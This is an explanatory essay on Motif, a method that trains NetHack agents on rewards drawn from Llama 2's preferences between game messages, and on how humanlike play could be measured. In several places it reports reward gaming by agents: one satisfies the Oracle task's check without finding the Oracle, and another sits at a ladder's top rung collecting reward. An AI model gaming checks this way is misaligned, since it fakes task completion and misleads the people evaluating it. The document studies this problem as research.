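# Do language-model priors make exploring game agents play more like people?

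## How does a language model's judgement reach an agent that explores a game?

Motif trains game-playing agents on a reward that comes from the preferences of a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried the method on NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987. They reported that their agents played more like people than agents trained on the game's own score, and that a sentence in the language model's prompt could steer the agents. Testing these claims requires knowing which parts of an agent's behaviour the language model could have influenced, which depends on how the agent was trained.

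### Rewards, keys and locked doors

In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, and after each action the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a choice of action, usually by giving every possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate this with a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In symbols, the agent maximises the expected value of

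r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Klissarov and colleagues introduce the difficulty with a key and a locked door. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when it opens the door and 0 at every other moment. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and when it happens to pick up the key, its reward is 0, the same as for walking into a wall. It can learn that the key is useful only after it has carried the key to the door by luck. Even then, the algorithm has to work out which of perhaps several hundred earlier actions led to the reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A person who has never seen the room picks up the key at once, because people know what keys are for.

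A reward of this kind, zero almost everywhere, is called a sparse reward. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is simple to define and reflects the goal accurately, as Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. But until the first success, it gives the learning algorithm no direction in which to improve.

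The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward to the environment's own reward, which is called extrinsic. The intrinsic reward is independent of the task's reward and encourages exploration or other behaviour, such as picking up a key. A designer can write intrinsic rewards by hand, but someone who knows the game has to write new ones for every task.

Researchers had long looked for an intrinsic reward that needs no such knowledge, and they often used novelty. In random network distillation, one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. It predicts well on familiar screens and poorly on unfamiliar ones, and the agent earns a reward proportional to the error. This reward would draw the agent to the key, but also to any stretch of floor it had not yet seen. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, trained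 NetHack agents on this reward alone, and the agents made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when it stayed the same in every game. The reward did help with some tasks and some types of hero when it was added to the task's own reward. The researchers explain its limits by the fact that a NetHack agent is constantly in some new state, so novelty hardly distinguishes a good direction from a bad one.

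Motif rewards an agent for events that look promising according to a language model's prior, meaning what the model treats as likely, useful or good before it has any experience of the task. The blog post *Motif*, from Mila, the Quebec AI institute where both of Motif's lead authors worked, notes that people who come to a door expect to find something new behind it. If the agent is rewarded for opening a door, the reward comes before the discovery, and the algorithm has a much shorter stretch of actions to sort through.

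The word "intrinsic" fits Motif's reward a little loosely. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, reserves the word for rewards computed only from what an agent observes during its lifetime. Motif's reward depends only on text that appears on the agent's screen, but the value given to that text comes from outside the agent's experience, from what people have written about keys, doors and dungeons.

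### NetHack

The player guides a single hero through a dungeon of more than 50 levels. To win, the hero has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carry it out and offer it to a god. People often need years to get good at the game, and most of them rely on other players' guides. Experts need tens of thousands of turns to win, and an ordinary winning game can take hundreds of thousands.

The program generates a new dungeon for every game, with rooms, doors, monsters and treasure in different places, so neither a person nor an agent can memorise a route. Light and walls limit what the hero can see, and some doors and passages stay hidden until the hero searches for them. Death is permanent, so the next game starts from nothing with a new hero. Küttler and colleagues note that players lose heroes to avoidable mistakes so often that they have an acronym for it, YASD ("Yet Another Stupid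 Death").

Deeper levels hold more dangerous monsters. The hero grows stronger by killing monsters and rising in experience level, so a hero who hurries down the stairs soon meets opponents that are far too strong. Another careful approach, which some people take, is to put off levelling up so that the monsters stay weak, because the game also matches its monsters to the hero's experience level. The hero starts with a pet, often a kitten or a little dog, that follows along and can help kill monsters. Many successful strategies depend on looking after the pet, but the rules allow the hero to attack it.

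The NetHack score has several parts. Each kill earns four times the monster's experience value, according to the NetHack Wiki, and identifying an unknown potion by drinking it earns 10 points. *Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4* lists 50 points for every level of depth below the first and one point for every gold piece beyond the starting amount. Depth points depend on the deepest level reached, so climbing and descending the same stairs adds nothing, but points from kills have no such limit. Early in the game, kills and depth make up most of the total. The score is at best a rough guide to skill, because experts can win the game while keeping their score as low as possible, and some do so for fun.

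NetHack suits Motif because the game prints a short message at the top of the screen after some events, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues found a message on about 10% to 20% of screens. Some messages describe good events, some describe bad ones, and many contain nothing of interest. Motif uses them as captions, so nobody has to build a system that describes the screen in words.

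Küttler and colleagues packaged NetHack for research in 2020 without changing its rules. Their environment offers the agent 93 actions and ran at about 14,000 steps per second on a laptop, fast enough for training runs of a billion steps. Even at that speed, the game remains hard for agents that start with no prior knowledge. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of games for language models, attributes this to sparse reward, difficult credit assignment, very long games and a large element of chance.

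### The test tasks

Klissarov and colleagues used five tasks from this environment. All five run on the same game, and only the extrinsic reward differs.

| Task | What earns the extrinsic reward | How often it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Any increase in the game score | Often |
| Staircase | Entering dungeon level 2 (50 points) | Once |
| Staircase (level 3) | Entering dungeon level 3 (50 points) | Once |
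| Staircase (level 4) | Entering dungeon level 4 (50 points) | Once |
| Oracle | Finding the Oracle (50 points) | Once |

The Oracle is a character who lives somewhere between levels five and nine. To reach her, a hero has to survive several levels of increasingly dangerous monsters and then often search a whole level, with no reward along the way. When Küttler and colleagues tried their own agents on the task in 2020, one type of hero succeeded in one lucky game, and the other types never did. The environment checks automatically whether the agent has found her, and a Motif agent later learned to satisfy that check without travelling to her.

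### Llama 2 compares half a million pairs of messages

The researchers first collected messages for the language model to judge. They trained ordinary agents on the game score for a billion steps, using ten different random seeds, and recorded 100 games per seed at every 100 million steps. This produced roughly 10,000 games, from clumsy early ones to fairly competent late ones. They then drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million observations. They did not record the agents' actions or rewards.

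The annotator, the language model that compares the messages, was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. The researchers instructed it to act as an honest judge of good play. For each pair, it had to write down what it knew about NetHack and the game's goal, analyse the two messages, and then answer 1, 2 or None. The standard prompt also contains a one-sentence hint, which reads "Prefer agents that maximize the score in the game" and gives killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as examples. The annotator's choices could therefore reflect the researchers' rough description of good play as well as its own prior.

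Two of the published answers show what these comparisons were like. In the first, Llama 2 had to choose between "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone." It chose the staircase and the helmet, explaining that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon and a helmet helps in combat. The choice is sensible, but the reason given for the staircase is wrong, since this one leads up. Klissarov and colleagues present the answer as foresight. In the second, Llama 2 compared an empty message with "It's solid stone." and answered None, explaining that neither revealed anything about progress.

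Without the None option, forced choices between two dull messages would add noise. When both messages were identical, which happened in roughly 5% to 10% of pairs, the researchers recorded a tie without consulting the model. If an answer contained no recognisable choice, they asked once more and dropped the pair if that failed too. About 90% of the prompts produced a usable answer. According to the documentation for the public code of Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues' *Motif*, the process takes about 72 hours of graphics-processor time per 100,000 pairs, or about 360 hours for the full set.

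This method works only if the annotating model has accurate information about the game. Llama 2's answer to a simple question about NetHack correctly described the Amulet, the random dungeons and permanent death. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, answered that NetHack is a first-person shooter. NetHack is a favourable case because its players have written a large wiki and many guides, and language models learn from that kind of text.

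### From preferences to numbers

A reinforcement learning algorithm cannot use half a million verdicts of the form "this one rather than that one". It needs a number for each message. To get one, Klissarov and colleagues trained a reward model, a small neural network that reads a message character by character and outputs a single score, r. They linked scores to preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

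P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Here P(a beats b) is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers message a to message b. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If a scores 1 point higher than b, the probability is about 0.73, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

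Training starts with arbitrary scores and corrects them pair by pair. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is −log P for the annotator's choice. If Llama 2 preferred "The door opens." to "It's solid stone.", the loss is about 0.69 when both messages have the same score and about 0.13 when the door message leads by 2, so training pushes the two scores apart. For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible verdicts, which is lowest when the scores are equal. After ten passes through the training pairs, every message has a score on one common scale. The network can also score messages that were never in the data, because it works on the letters and can use a new message's resemblance to those it was trained on.

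The messages at the top of that scale included "The door opens.", "With great effort you move the boulder.", "You descend the stairs." and many reports of kills. Those near the bottom included an error notice about an unknown command and two messages about kicking at a pet, one a kitten and the other a little dog. Some placements are odd, such as "It's a wall." near the top. The researchers also noticed a general bias towards longer messages, which has nothing to do with good play.

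The reward model can learn the language model's preferences only if they follow some pattern. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes a case where they did not. It rebuilt Motif in a setting where the language model had to compare stretches of play without knowing the agent's goal. The reward model predicted 50.2% of the preferences on held-out pairs correctly, no better than chance. The paper attributes this to the missing goal. In NetHack, the language model always had a goal to judge by, since even the simplest Motif prompt names the game and asks for its goal.

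### The final reward

Klissarov and colleagues did not give the raw scores to the agent. They first rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which fixes the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley-Terry scores. Then they applied two further changes. With m for a message, the intrinsic reward is

R(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where ε is a cut-off and N(m) is the number of times that the message has appeared in the current game, this time included.

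They set the cut-off at the median, so messages that score in the lower half give no reward. They did this to reduce noise, because Llama 2 makes mistakes and small differences among poor messages mean little. But the cut-off also removes warnings. A message about kicking the kitten ranks near the bottom, yet after the cut-off it gives a reward of 0, the same as a mediocre message. The agent receives rewards for events that the annotator rated highly but no penalties for events that it rated poorly. If such an agent avoids something harmful, it does so because the harm reduces its later rewards, above all by killing the hero.

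The division by N(m)³ makes repetition nearly worthless. Suppose a message is worth 1 the first time it appears in a game. The second time it earns 1/8, the third time 1/27, the fourth 1/64. Even if the agent could trigger the message for ever, the sum

1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …

never exceeds about 1.2. The game score works differently. A monster with an experience value of 1 adds 4 points when the hero kills it, and another just like it adds 4 more.

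| Times the same event has happened | Motif reward this time | Motif reward in all | Game score in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 1.162 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.198 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 1.202 | 400 |

(The two rewards use different units, so the thing to compare is how each column grows.)

To keep earning this reward, an agent has to find messages that it has not yet seen in the current game. Messages with different wording are counted separately. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" have separate counts, so killing a fourth newt earns almost no reward, but killing a first gecko earns the full reward. "3 gold pieces" and "4 gold pieces" also have separate counts. All counts reset to zero at the start of each game.

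This preference for variety comes entirely from the researchers' formula, not from Llama 2. The agents also need it, because they fell into endless loops when Klissarov and colleagues removed the count. The annotator had rated messages about armour and weapons highly, as most players would, but that version of the task had no action for picking these items up. The agent kept going after objects it could never use.

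### Training the agent

Once the reward is fixed, the agent is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Klissarov and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates whether each action led to a better or worse outcome than expected. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. It also limits the size of each update so that one lucky stretch of play doesn't undo earlier learning. The agent played 480 games in parallel, and the public code trains for two billion steps by default. At the speed the researchers report, about 20,000 frames per second, that takes a little over a day on a single graphics processor.

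The agent's network receives far more information than the reward model does: the message, the hero's statistics (health, hunger, experience and so on) and a view of the map around the hero.

At each step the agent earns a weighted sum of the two rewards:

total reward = 0.1 × intrinsic reward + w × extrinsic reward

Klissarov and colleagues compared agents that were trained on different rewards. With w = 0, the agent is Motif-only and receives no reward from the game. With w above zero, it is a combined agent; the researchers used 0.1 for the score task and 10 for the staircase and Oracle tasks. A score-trained agent has the game score as its reward and no intrinsic part. In the Oracle task, success is worth 50 × 10 = 500 to a combined agent, whereas a message of value 1 is worth 0.1 on its first appearance. Once a combined agent has earned the 500 by chance, its reward strongly favours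 earning it again, by whatever route it found.

### What stays out of the language model's reach

Llama 2 compared two lines of game text without seeing the map or the hero's health, hunger, position or recent history. "You descend the stairs." has the same score whether the hero is in full health or one blow from death, so the reward cannot favour going down only when the hero is strong enough. If a Motif agent is careful about when it descends, it learned that timing through play, under a reward that stops when the hero dies.

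The language model did not choose any actions either. The researchers designed it that way because they reasoned that judging is often easier than doing. For example, someone who could never win at NetHack can still tell that finding a hidden door is better than starving. They also tried having a language model pick the moves in 2023 and report that it made no progress, though they spent little effort on the prompts.

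Llama 2 also never evaluated the trained agent's play. It finished its comparisons before training began, and all the messages it compared came from other agents that had been playing to maximize the game score. Klissarov and colleagues did not update the reward model afterwards. If the new agent finds a strange way to produce highly rated messages, the reward model still rates them as before, and Llama 2 does not reassess them.

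Later systems changed parts of this design. *MaestroMotif* (2024) uses preferences from the newer Llama 3.1 to build a separate reward for each of several skills, where Motif has one reward for everything. Zheng and colleagues removed the need for data collected in advance. They objected that Motif first needs a billion steps of play by score-trained agents, which presupposes the dense, workable reward that an intrinsic reward is supposed to replace. Their system sends the agent's own messages to a language model during training and updates the reward as the responses arrive. In their best version, the language model simply labels single messages as helpful or unhelpful. This version matched Motif on every task they tried except the Oracle, where it still did well. The labelled messages come from the agent being trained, but they cover very few of its steps, about 810,000 out of two billion,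 or one in 2,500.

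## What would count as playing like a human?

Klissarov and colleagues based their report of humanlike play on comparisons between agents and on their own sense of what a person would do. They did not compare the agents' play with recorded human games. "Like a human" can also mean several things, which call for different evidence.

| Sense of "like a human" | What a researcher can measure |
|---|---|
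| Similar actions or situations | How many game states both the agent and people reach |
| Similar learning speed | How far apart their times to a first success are |
| Human appearance | How often observers take the agent for a person |
| Respect for what players value | How often the agent does something players would object to, such as killing the pet or faking a win |

An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. The Motif-only agent killed its pet about a third of the time, whereas the score-trained agent almost always did, so the Motif-only agent came closer to what players would want. But Motif's default training lasts two billion steps, so its agents learn far more slowly than people do. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) collected games by 48,454 people, which total just under ten billion recorded screens, or about 200,000 per person. One agent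 therefore gets roughly 10,000 times as much practice as the average player in the collection.

### Reaching the same situations

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured how much the screens that agents saw overlapped with those that people saw. They used three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a Minecraft task in which the player chops wood. One of their seven agents acted at random, one did nothing, and one learned from the task's reward alone. The other four each learned from one of two intrinsic rewards for novelty, either alone or combined with the task's reward. Two of these four did not play Minecraft, which left 26 agent-game pairs.

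Two screens rarely match pixel for pixel, so the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 cells with four levels of brightness. They then calculated the Jaccard index:

overlap = (different screens that both the agent and people saw) / (different screens that either saw)

Suppose a person sees four different screens and an agent sees six, two of which match the person's. Together they see eight, so the overlap index is 2/8, or 0.25. A more thorough agent that sees all four of the person's screens and 36 others scores only 4/40, or 0.1. The index leaves out the order of the screens, how often each one came up, and what the player did there.

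Matusch and colleagues then checked which other quantities rise and fall with this overlap across the 26 pairings.

| Quantity | Correlation with human overlap |
|---|---|
| Input entropy (how varied the agent's screens are) | 0.89 |
| Information gain (how much the agent's experience reveals about how the game works) | 0.79 |
| Task reward | 0.67 |
| Empowerment (how strongly the agent's actions affect what it sees next) | 0.66 |

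Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for building agents that behave like people. Their results support this for input entropy and information gain, but empowerment did no better than task reward. Every game also included the agent that did nothing and scored lowest on every measure, which alone raises the correlations.

The overlaps were tiny, reaching at most about 3.5% in Breakout and 0.004% in Minecraft. Sample size explains part of this, because people supplied about 250,000 frames for each Atari game and each agent supplied 100 million. In Seaquest, the random agent overlapped with people about twice as much as the agent trained only on task reward (0.31% against 0.15%), though few people would conclude that random play is more human.

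The link with variety matters for Motif because its formula gives almost no reward for repeated messages. A Motif agent might come to share more situations with people because it seeks variety, regardless of which messages Llama 2 preferred.

### Learning at the same speed

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI players on small video games whose rules the player has to discover. They counted the steps each player needed for a first win on each level, and compared the two sets of counts using earth mover's distance. If we picture each set as piles of earth along a line, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves.

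When both sets contain the same number of results, the calculation is short. Sort each set, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on up to the largest, and average the gaps. The counts in this study ranged over three orders of magnitude, so the researchers took logarithms first. In base 10, the counts 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3. Here is an invented example:

| Steps to first win | Person | Agent A | Agent B |
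|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Level 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Level 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Distance from the person | – | 1 | 0 |

Agent A needs ten times as many steps as the person on every level, so every gap is 1 and the distance is 1. Without logarithms, the distance would be 3,330 steps, and level 3 would account for nine tenths of it. Agent B is slow on the level the person finds easy and fast on the one the person finds hard, but its distance is 0, a perfect match, because sorting discards which level each count came from.

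Botos and colleagues pooled all games and levels in this way for their main comparison, in which most of the language models came much closer to people than agents trained from scratch did. They also looked at each game separately. Because a level that a player never wins has no time to first win, they reported how far each player got as well. In NetHack, where people win fewer than 2% of the games in Hambro and colleagues' collection, a researcher would have to pick an easier milestone, such as first reaching dungeon level 4.

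### Passing for a person

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) asked 60 judges to tell human players from agents in a commercial 3D video game. Players had to cross the map to reach a target, which took people 26 seconds on average. One agent received only a few numbers, such as its position and its distance from the target. The other, called the hybrid agent, also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Both agents learned to reach the target reliably.

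Sixty judges each watched ten pairs of videos and chose the one in each pair more likely to show a human player. The thirty who saw people paired with the hybrid agent picked the person 84% of the time, and the thirty who saw people paired with the numbers-only agent did so 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so neither agent passed for human, even though both were good at the task.

Every judge also compared the two agents directly in four pairs. On average, judges chose the hybrid agent as more human in 78% of these pairs in one group and 62% in the other. Yet judges had told the hybrid apart from a real person more easily than the other agent (84% against 77%). Chance may explain this discrepancy, because the difference is small and the groups had different judges. Devlin and colleagues suspect that such judgements depend on what else the judge has just seen.

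Human judges are slow and expensive, so Devlin and colleagues also trained six automatic classifiers to judge whether a player was human. The best one told people from agents 85% of the time, but all six did poorly at predicting which of two agents the judges would find more human. Klissarov and colleagues' claim depends on this harder comparison, because it ranks one agent above another. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using such a classifier as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit it if it is fixed.

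A test like this would be harder to run on NetHack. Games are so long that judges would have to work from excerpts, and they would need to know the game well enough to notice odd play.

### Respecting what players value

A researcher can test for this sense of "like a human" by counting particular events, such as pet deaths. Establishing what players value is harder. Klissarov and colleagues wrote that most people would not kill the pet unless the game forced them to, but they gave no figures from human games.

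The game's rules give players some reason to spare their pets. Killing a pet lowers the hero's alignment record, according to NetHackWiki's *Black pudding*, and some later stages of the game require a good record. *Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4* lists bonus points for pets standing next to a hero who wins or escapes from the dungeon, though an agent that always dies early never collects them. A person may spare a pet out of fondness or because it is useful, and counting dead pets can't distinguish these motives.

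Faked success is easier to judge because an agent that passes the Oracle task's check without finding the Oracle has not done the task, regardless of how people usually play.

### Human games to compare with

The 1.5 million games that Hambro and colleagues collected come from a public server where people played between 2009 and 2020. Each game has a recording of the screens and a summary that includes the hero's role (healer, wizard and so on), the score, the deepest level reached, the number of turns and the cause of death. The recordings do not include keypresses, so a researcher can compare situations directly but has to infer actions from the changes between screens. The summaries do not include information about pets, so checking the claim about pets would mean searching the screens.

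The same researchers recorded about 110,000 games by AutoAscend, a hand-programmed bot that won a NetHack competition in 2021. Together, the two collections show how easily a comparison with "people" can mislead.

| | People | AutoAscend |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
| Median length in turns | 3,766 | 20,414 |
| Games in which the hero never ate | 21% | 0.9% |
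| Games won | 1.46% | 0% |

The bot's median score is more than six times the human median, but the human mean is more than twelve times the bot's. Most human games end quickly with what the NetHack community considers a beginner's score, while a few experts score extremely high. Human players' heroes also ate less than the bot's, probably because many of them died before they got hungry.

A fair comparison therefore has to match the stage of the game, for example by looking only at the first 2,000 turns or only at dungeon level 3. It also has to match skill, or an agent that dies early will look human because most people die early too. The hero's role matters as well. In *Katakomba* (2023), a set of tools and benchmarks for learning from recorded NetHack games, the median score is 2,043 for healers and 11,964 for barbarians of the same race.

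Other differences are harder to remove. People on the server could save a game and return days later, and could look things up in the wiki. Many played for fun or to discover things, with no particular interest in the score. The recordings also span several versions of NetHack with somewhat different rules. Any measure of likeness also needs a baseline for how similarly people play to each other. A 3% overlap between an agent and a person would suggest close likeness if two people typically overlapped by 4%, but not if they overlapped by 60%.

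### People exploit games too

An agent that earns points in a way that defeats the purpose of the game may still be playing like a person, because people have done this in NetHack for decades. The best-known example is pudding farming. A black pudding is a monster that splits in two when the hero hits it with an iron weapon. Before version 3.6.0, each pudding that the hero killed left a corpse and sometimes an item. NetHackWiki's *Pudding farming* describes how players deliberately used a weak weapon so that the puddings would divide faster than they died. Experts filled whole levels with puddings and harvested hundreds of pages of items, and some automated the work. Players were discussing the technique as early as 1993.

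Farming also raises the score, because the points for kills have no limit. In the forum thread *highest scoring nethack game*, a player calls the score "broken" and reports that several games had ended on exactly 2,147,483,647, the largest number the score counter could hold. Winning doubles the score, so a player aiming for that figure has to keep the score below half of it until the end. According to NetHackWiki's *Notable players*, one expert won 13 games in a row in a 2012 tournament, with every role, and finished each with the highest score a larger counter could hold. Another worked out how to predict the game's random numbers and got hundreds of wishes in a row from fountains.

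Speedrunners, who try to win as fast as possible, break other habits of ordinary play. A first win usually takes 50,000 to 100,000 turns, according to NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension*, while the record in one standard version is 2,130. The page's advice to speedrunners is to leave levels unexplored and avoid monsters rather than fight them. Klissarov and colleagues treated a rush down the dungeon as a sign that the score-trained agent played less like a person, but some of the best human players also rush, with survival skills the agent lacks.

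So exploiting the rules does not by itself make play unhuman, but people do argue about it. Critics of pudding farming called it "scumming", and one player joked that it was its own punishment. In version 3.6.0, the developers changed the rules so that puddings left no corpses and the copies earned far fewer points. They also fixed some glitches because they had seen speedrunners use them, according to TASVideos, a site about tool-assisted speedruns. Players also invented rankings that don't reward a high score. The annual November tournament had 17 leaderboards in 2026, including one for the fewest turns and one for the lowest-scoring win, according to NetHackWiki's *The November NetHack Tournament*.

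This leaves at least three conflicting standards. Typical play is mostly beginners' play, so an agent that copied it faithfully would soon die. Expert play includes farming and speedrunning. Intended play is what the developers had in mind, which outsiders can only partly infer from the rules and from what the developers later changed. Even Hambro and colleagues had to judge which games to count. They removed games that people had abandoned within ten turns, since these players seemed to be restarting until they got a good hero. They also removed one game that overflowed the turn counter, because they doubted that its player was trying to win.

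In Klissarov and colleagues' picture of humanlike play, the hero fights, gains experience, stays alive and spares the pet. This is closest to the careful play of someone who hopes to win. A language model could plausibly have learned this picture from guides written by NetHack players, though players have also written guides to pudding farming. A better test of the picture would compare an agent's first few dungeon levels with those of people who have won before, playing the same role, rather than with the average human game, which would be a poor standard.

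## Do Motif's NetHack agents play more like people than score-trained agents?

The Motif-only agent played more like a careful person who hopes to win than the score-trained agent did. It fought more, lived longer and killed its pet far less often. Llama 2's preferences may explain only part of this difference, because the game score encourages the score-trained agent both to rush downstairs and to kill its pet.

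### Three styles of play

Klissarov and colleagues thought the game score was too narrow to describe play in a game as complex as NetHack, so they also compared the agents on measures such as kills, experience level and lifespan.

| Agent | Style of play |
|---|---|
| Score-trained | Hurries down the dungeon, collects gold on the new levels, and dies early |
| Motif-only | Kills more monsters, gains more experience levels and stays alive longer |
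| Combined | Uses similar fighting skills to go deeper, gives up some lifespan, and collects the most gold and the highest score |

The Motif-only agent also scored higher than the score-trained agent, although it never received the score as a reward. As far as the researchers knew, no deep reinforcement learning agent trained only on an intrinsic reward had done this before in a complex game with frequent rewards. The scores are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds. The paper does not give the number of runs used to compare playing styles.

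An agent can do badly on the measure it is trained to maximize if the reward encourages a bad habit. Each new dungeon level adds 50 points, while the weakest monsters add 4 points each, so descending one level earns about as much as a dozen easy kills. But a hero that descends too early meets monsters it cannot beat and loses the points it could have earned by living longer. The algorithm is supposed to account for that loss, but to do so it has to connect a death to a staircase taken hundreds of steps earlier. When Klissarov and colleagues gave the game score more weight in the combined agent's reward, its final score tended to fall, eventually to the level of the score-trained agent.

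The Motif-only agent has less incentive to descend quickly than an agent trained on the game score, which gives the same 50 points for every new level. Llama 2 rated "You descend the stairs." highly, but the count in Motif's formula greatly reduces the reward for each further descent. Some of the agent's patience therefore comes from the formula and would be there even if Llama 2's ratings didn't favor caution.

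A long life and many kills don't necessarily mean careful play either. *MaestroMotif* warns that an agent can reach very high scores by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters, which brings it hardly any closer to winning. However, the agent trained only on Motif's reward made significant progress on the tasks of reaching levels 3 and 4, where agents trained only on the task's own reward never succeeded. New levels have new monsters and therefore new messages, which gives the agent a reason to move on.

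Later researchers have confirmed that agents can play competently when trained on a language model's preferences without the game score. Zheng and colleagues trained agents only on rewards of this kind, using the newer Llama 3.1, and measured experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored. Their best version beat Motif on three of the four. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports the score alongside a progress scale that the makers of the BALROG benchmark derived from human games. All these measures track how far an agent gets. A speedrunner and a cautious player could do equally well on them, so they cannot show which agent plays more like a person.

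### A dispute about "safe"

In a forum post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (2023), the Motif researchers wrote that their agents played conservatively and went deeper only when it was safe. A NetHack player objected in the comments that safety is very relative in this game. The player wrote that exploring a level before leaving it is a good idea for anyone who isn't racing, but that a hero who stays on level 1 eventually starves because the occasional goblin or lichen corpse is not enough food.

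One of Motif's lead authors agreed that safety is relative and suggested only that Motif's agent perhaps plays a bit more safely, given its abilities. The author said the agent does go down some levels, but less aggressively than the score-trained agent, which descends fast, gets surrounded by enemies and dies.

The modest version of the claim fits the evidence better. Motif's reward does not depend on the hero's health. The original claim would need a comparison of the hero's condition at the moment of each descent, and nobody has published one. In the standard environment, the hero could not eat most of what it carried. Klissarov and colleagues had already changed this by adding an action that makes the hero eat a random item from its pack.

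### The messages Llama 2 preferred

We can also look for human judgement in the reward itself. Klissarov and colleagues used the reward model to score messages from comparisons held out of training, then published the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table groups some of them by subject.

| Subject | Among the most preferred | Among the least preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | "You find a hidden passage." "The door opens." "With great effort you move the boulder." | None listed |
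| Fighting | "You kill the grid bug!" "You hit the gnome lord!" | "It hits!" "You miss it." |
| Pets and bystanders | None listed | "You kick the kitten. The kitten jumps, nimbly evading your kick." "Really attack Sneem?" "You swap places with your kitten." |
| Food | "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" | "This orange is delicious! You feel weak now." |
| Other | "You see here a runed dagger." "It's a wall." | "Core dumped." "Unknown command 'M'." |

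A person would make many of the same choices. Hidden passages and opened doors lead to new areas, and most players would rather kill a grid bug than kick a kitten. The hint given to Llama 2 did not mention doors, boulders or pets, so its preferences for exploring and against kicking kittens probably come from its prior.

The ranking doesn't consistently separate cruel acts from harmless ones, though. Swapping places with a kitten, an ordinary and harmless move, ranks near the bottom along with the kicks. Llama 2 may have disfavored the kicks because they were cruel and the swap because it was unhelpful, but the reward model gives both a low score. Several other messages near the bottom refer only to "it", which gave Llama 2 little information about what had happened.

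No message in the published top group is about avoiding danger. In one of them, the hero hits a black naga hatchling and the hatchling bites back. So the agent's long survival is more likely something it learned in play, since its reward ends when the hero dies.

### Paying for a door before anyone looks behind it

Opening a door achieves nothing in itself. Klissarov and colleagues call the reward for it anticipatory, because it pays the agent for what the event is likely to lead to. They compare such a reward to a value function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a given situation:

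V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from situation s

Suppose a treasure worth 1 lies twenty steps beyond an open door and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Being at the door is then worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, even though the game gives no reward there. An ordinary agent has to find the treasure, probably many times, before its estimate of the door's value rises, while a Motif agent gets a reward at the door.

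Motif prompts Llama 2 to choose the message more likely to make progress towards the goal, which makes this outcome likely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which someone compares pairs of single steps from the same starting point and chooses by expected total reward, including future reward. A standard algorithm then fits a reward to these choices, assuming they reflect only immediate reward. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link every situation, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. Llama 2 lacked this perfect foresight and judged isolated messages, so the theorem does not apply directly to Motif, but it shows how a preference for promising events can turn into a reward for them.

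People also reward in anticipation when they teach. Thomaz (2006) studied people training a simulated robot by reinforcement learning and found that they used the reward to guide its next actions as well as to judge its past ones. They also gave more positive than negative feedback. Motif's reward shares both features, though the second comes from the researchers' cut-off, not from Llama 2. Unlike Thomaz's teachers, who changed their approach as they watched the robot learn, Llama 2 never saw a Motif agent play.

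Teachers may not intend their rewards to be collected like points. Ho (2015) raised this question about parents who give children stickers and owners who scold their dogs. A sticker can be a prize or a way of telling the child "that was the right thing to do". According to Marklund and colleagues, Ho's experiments showed that people often judge an action by comparing it with the best one available. An agent that treats such feedback as plain reward can learn to stay in situations that achieve nothing.

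In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to pass a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements, which gave it credit for climbing the ladder. The agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely, collecting reward.

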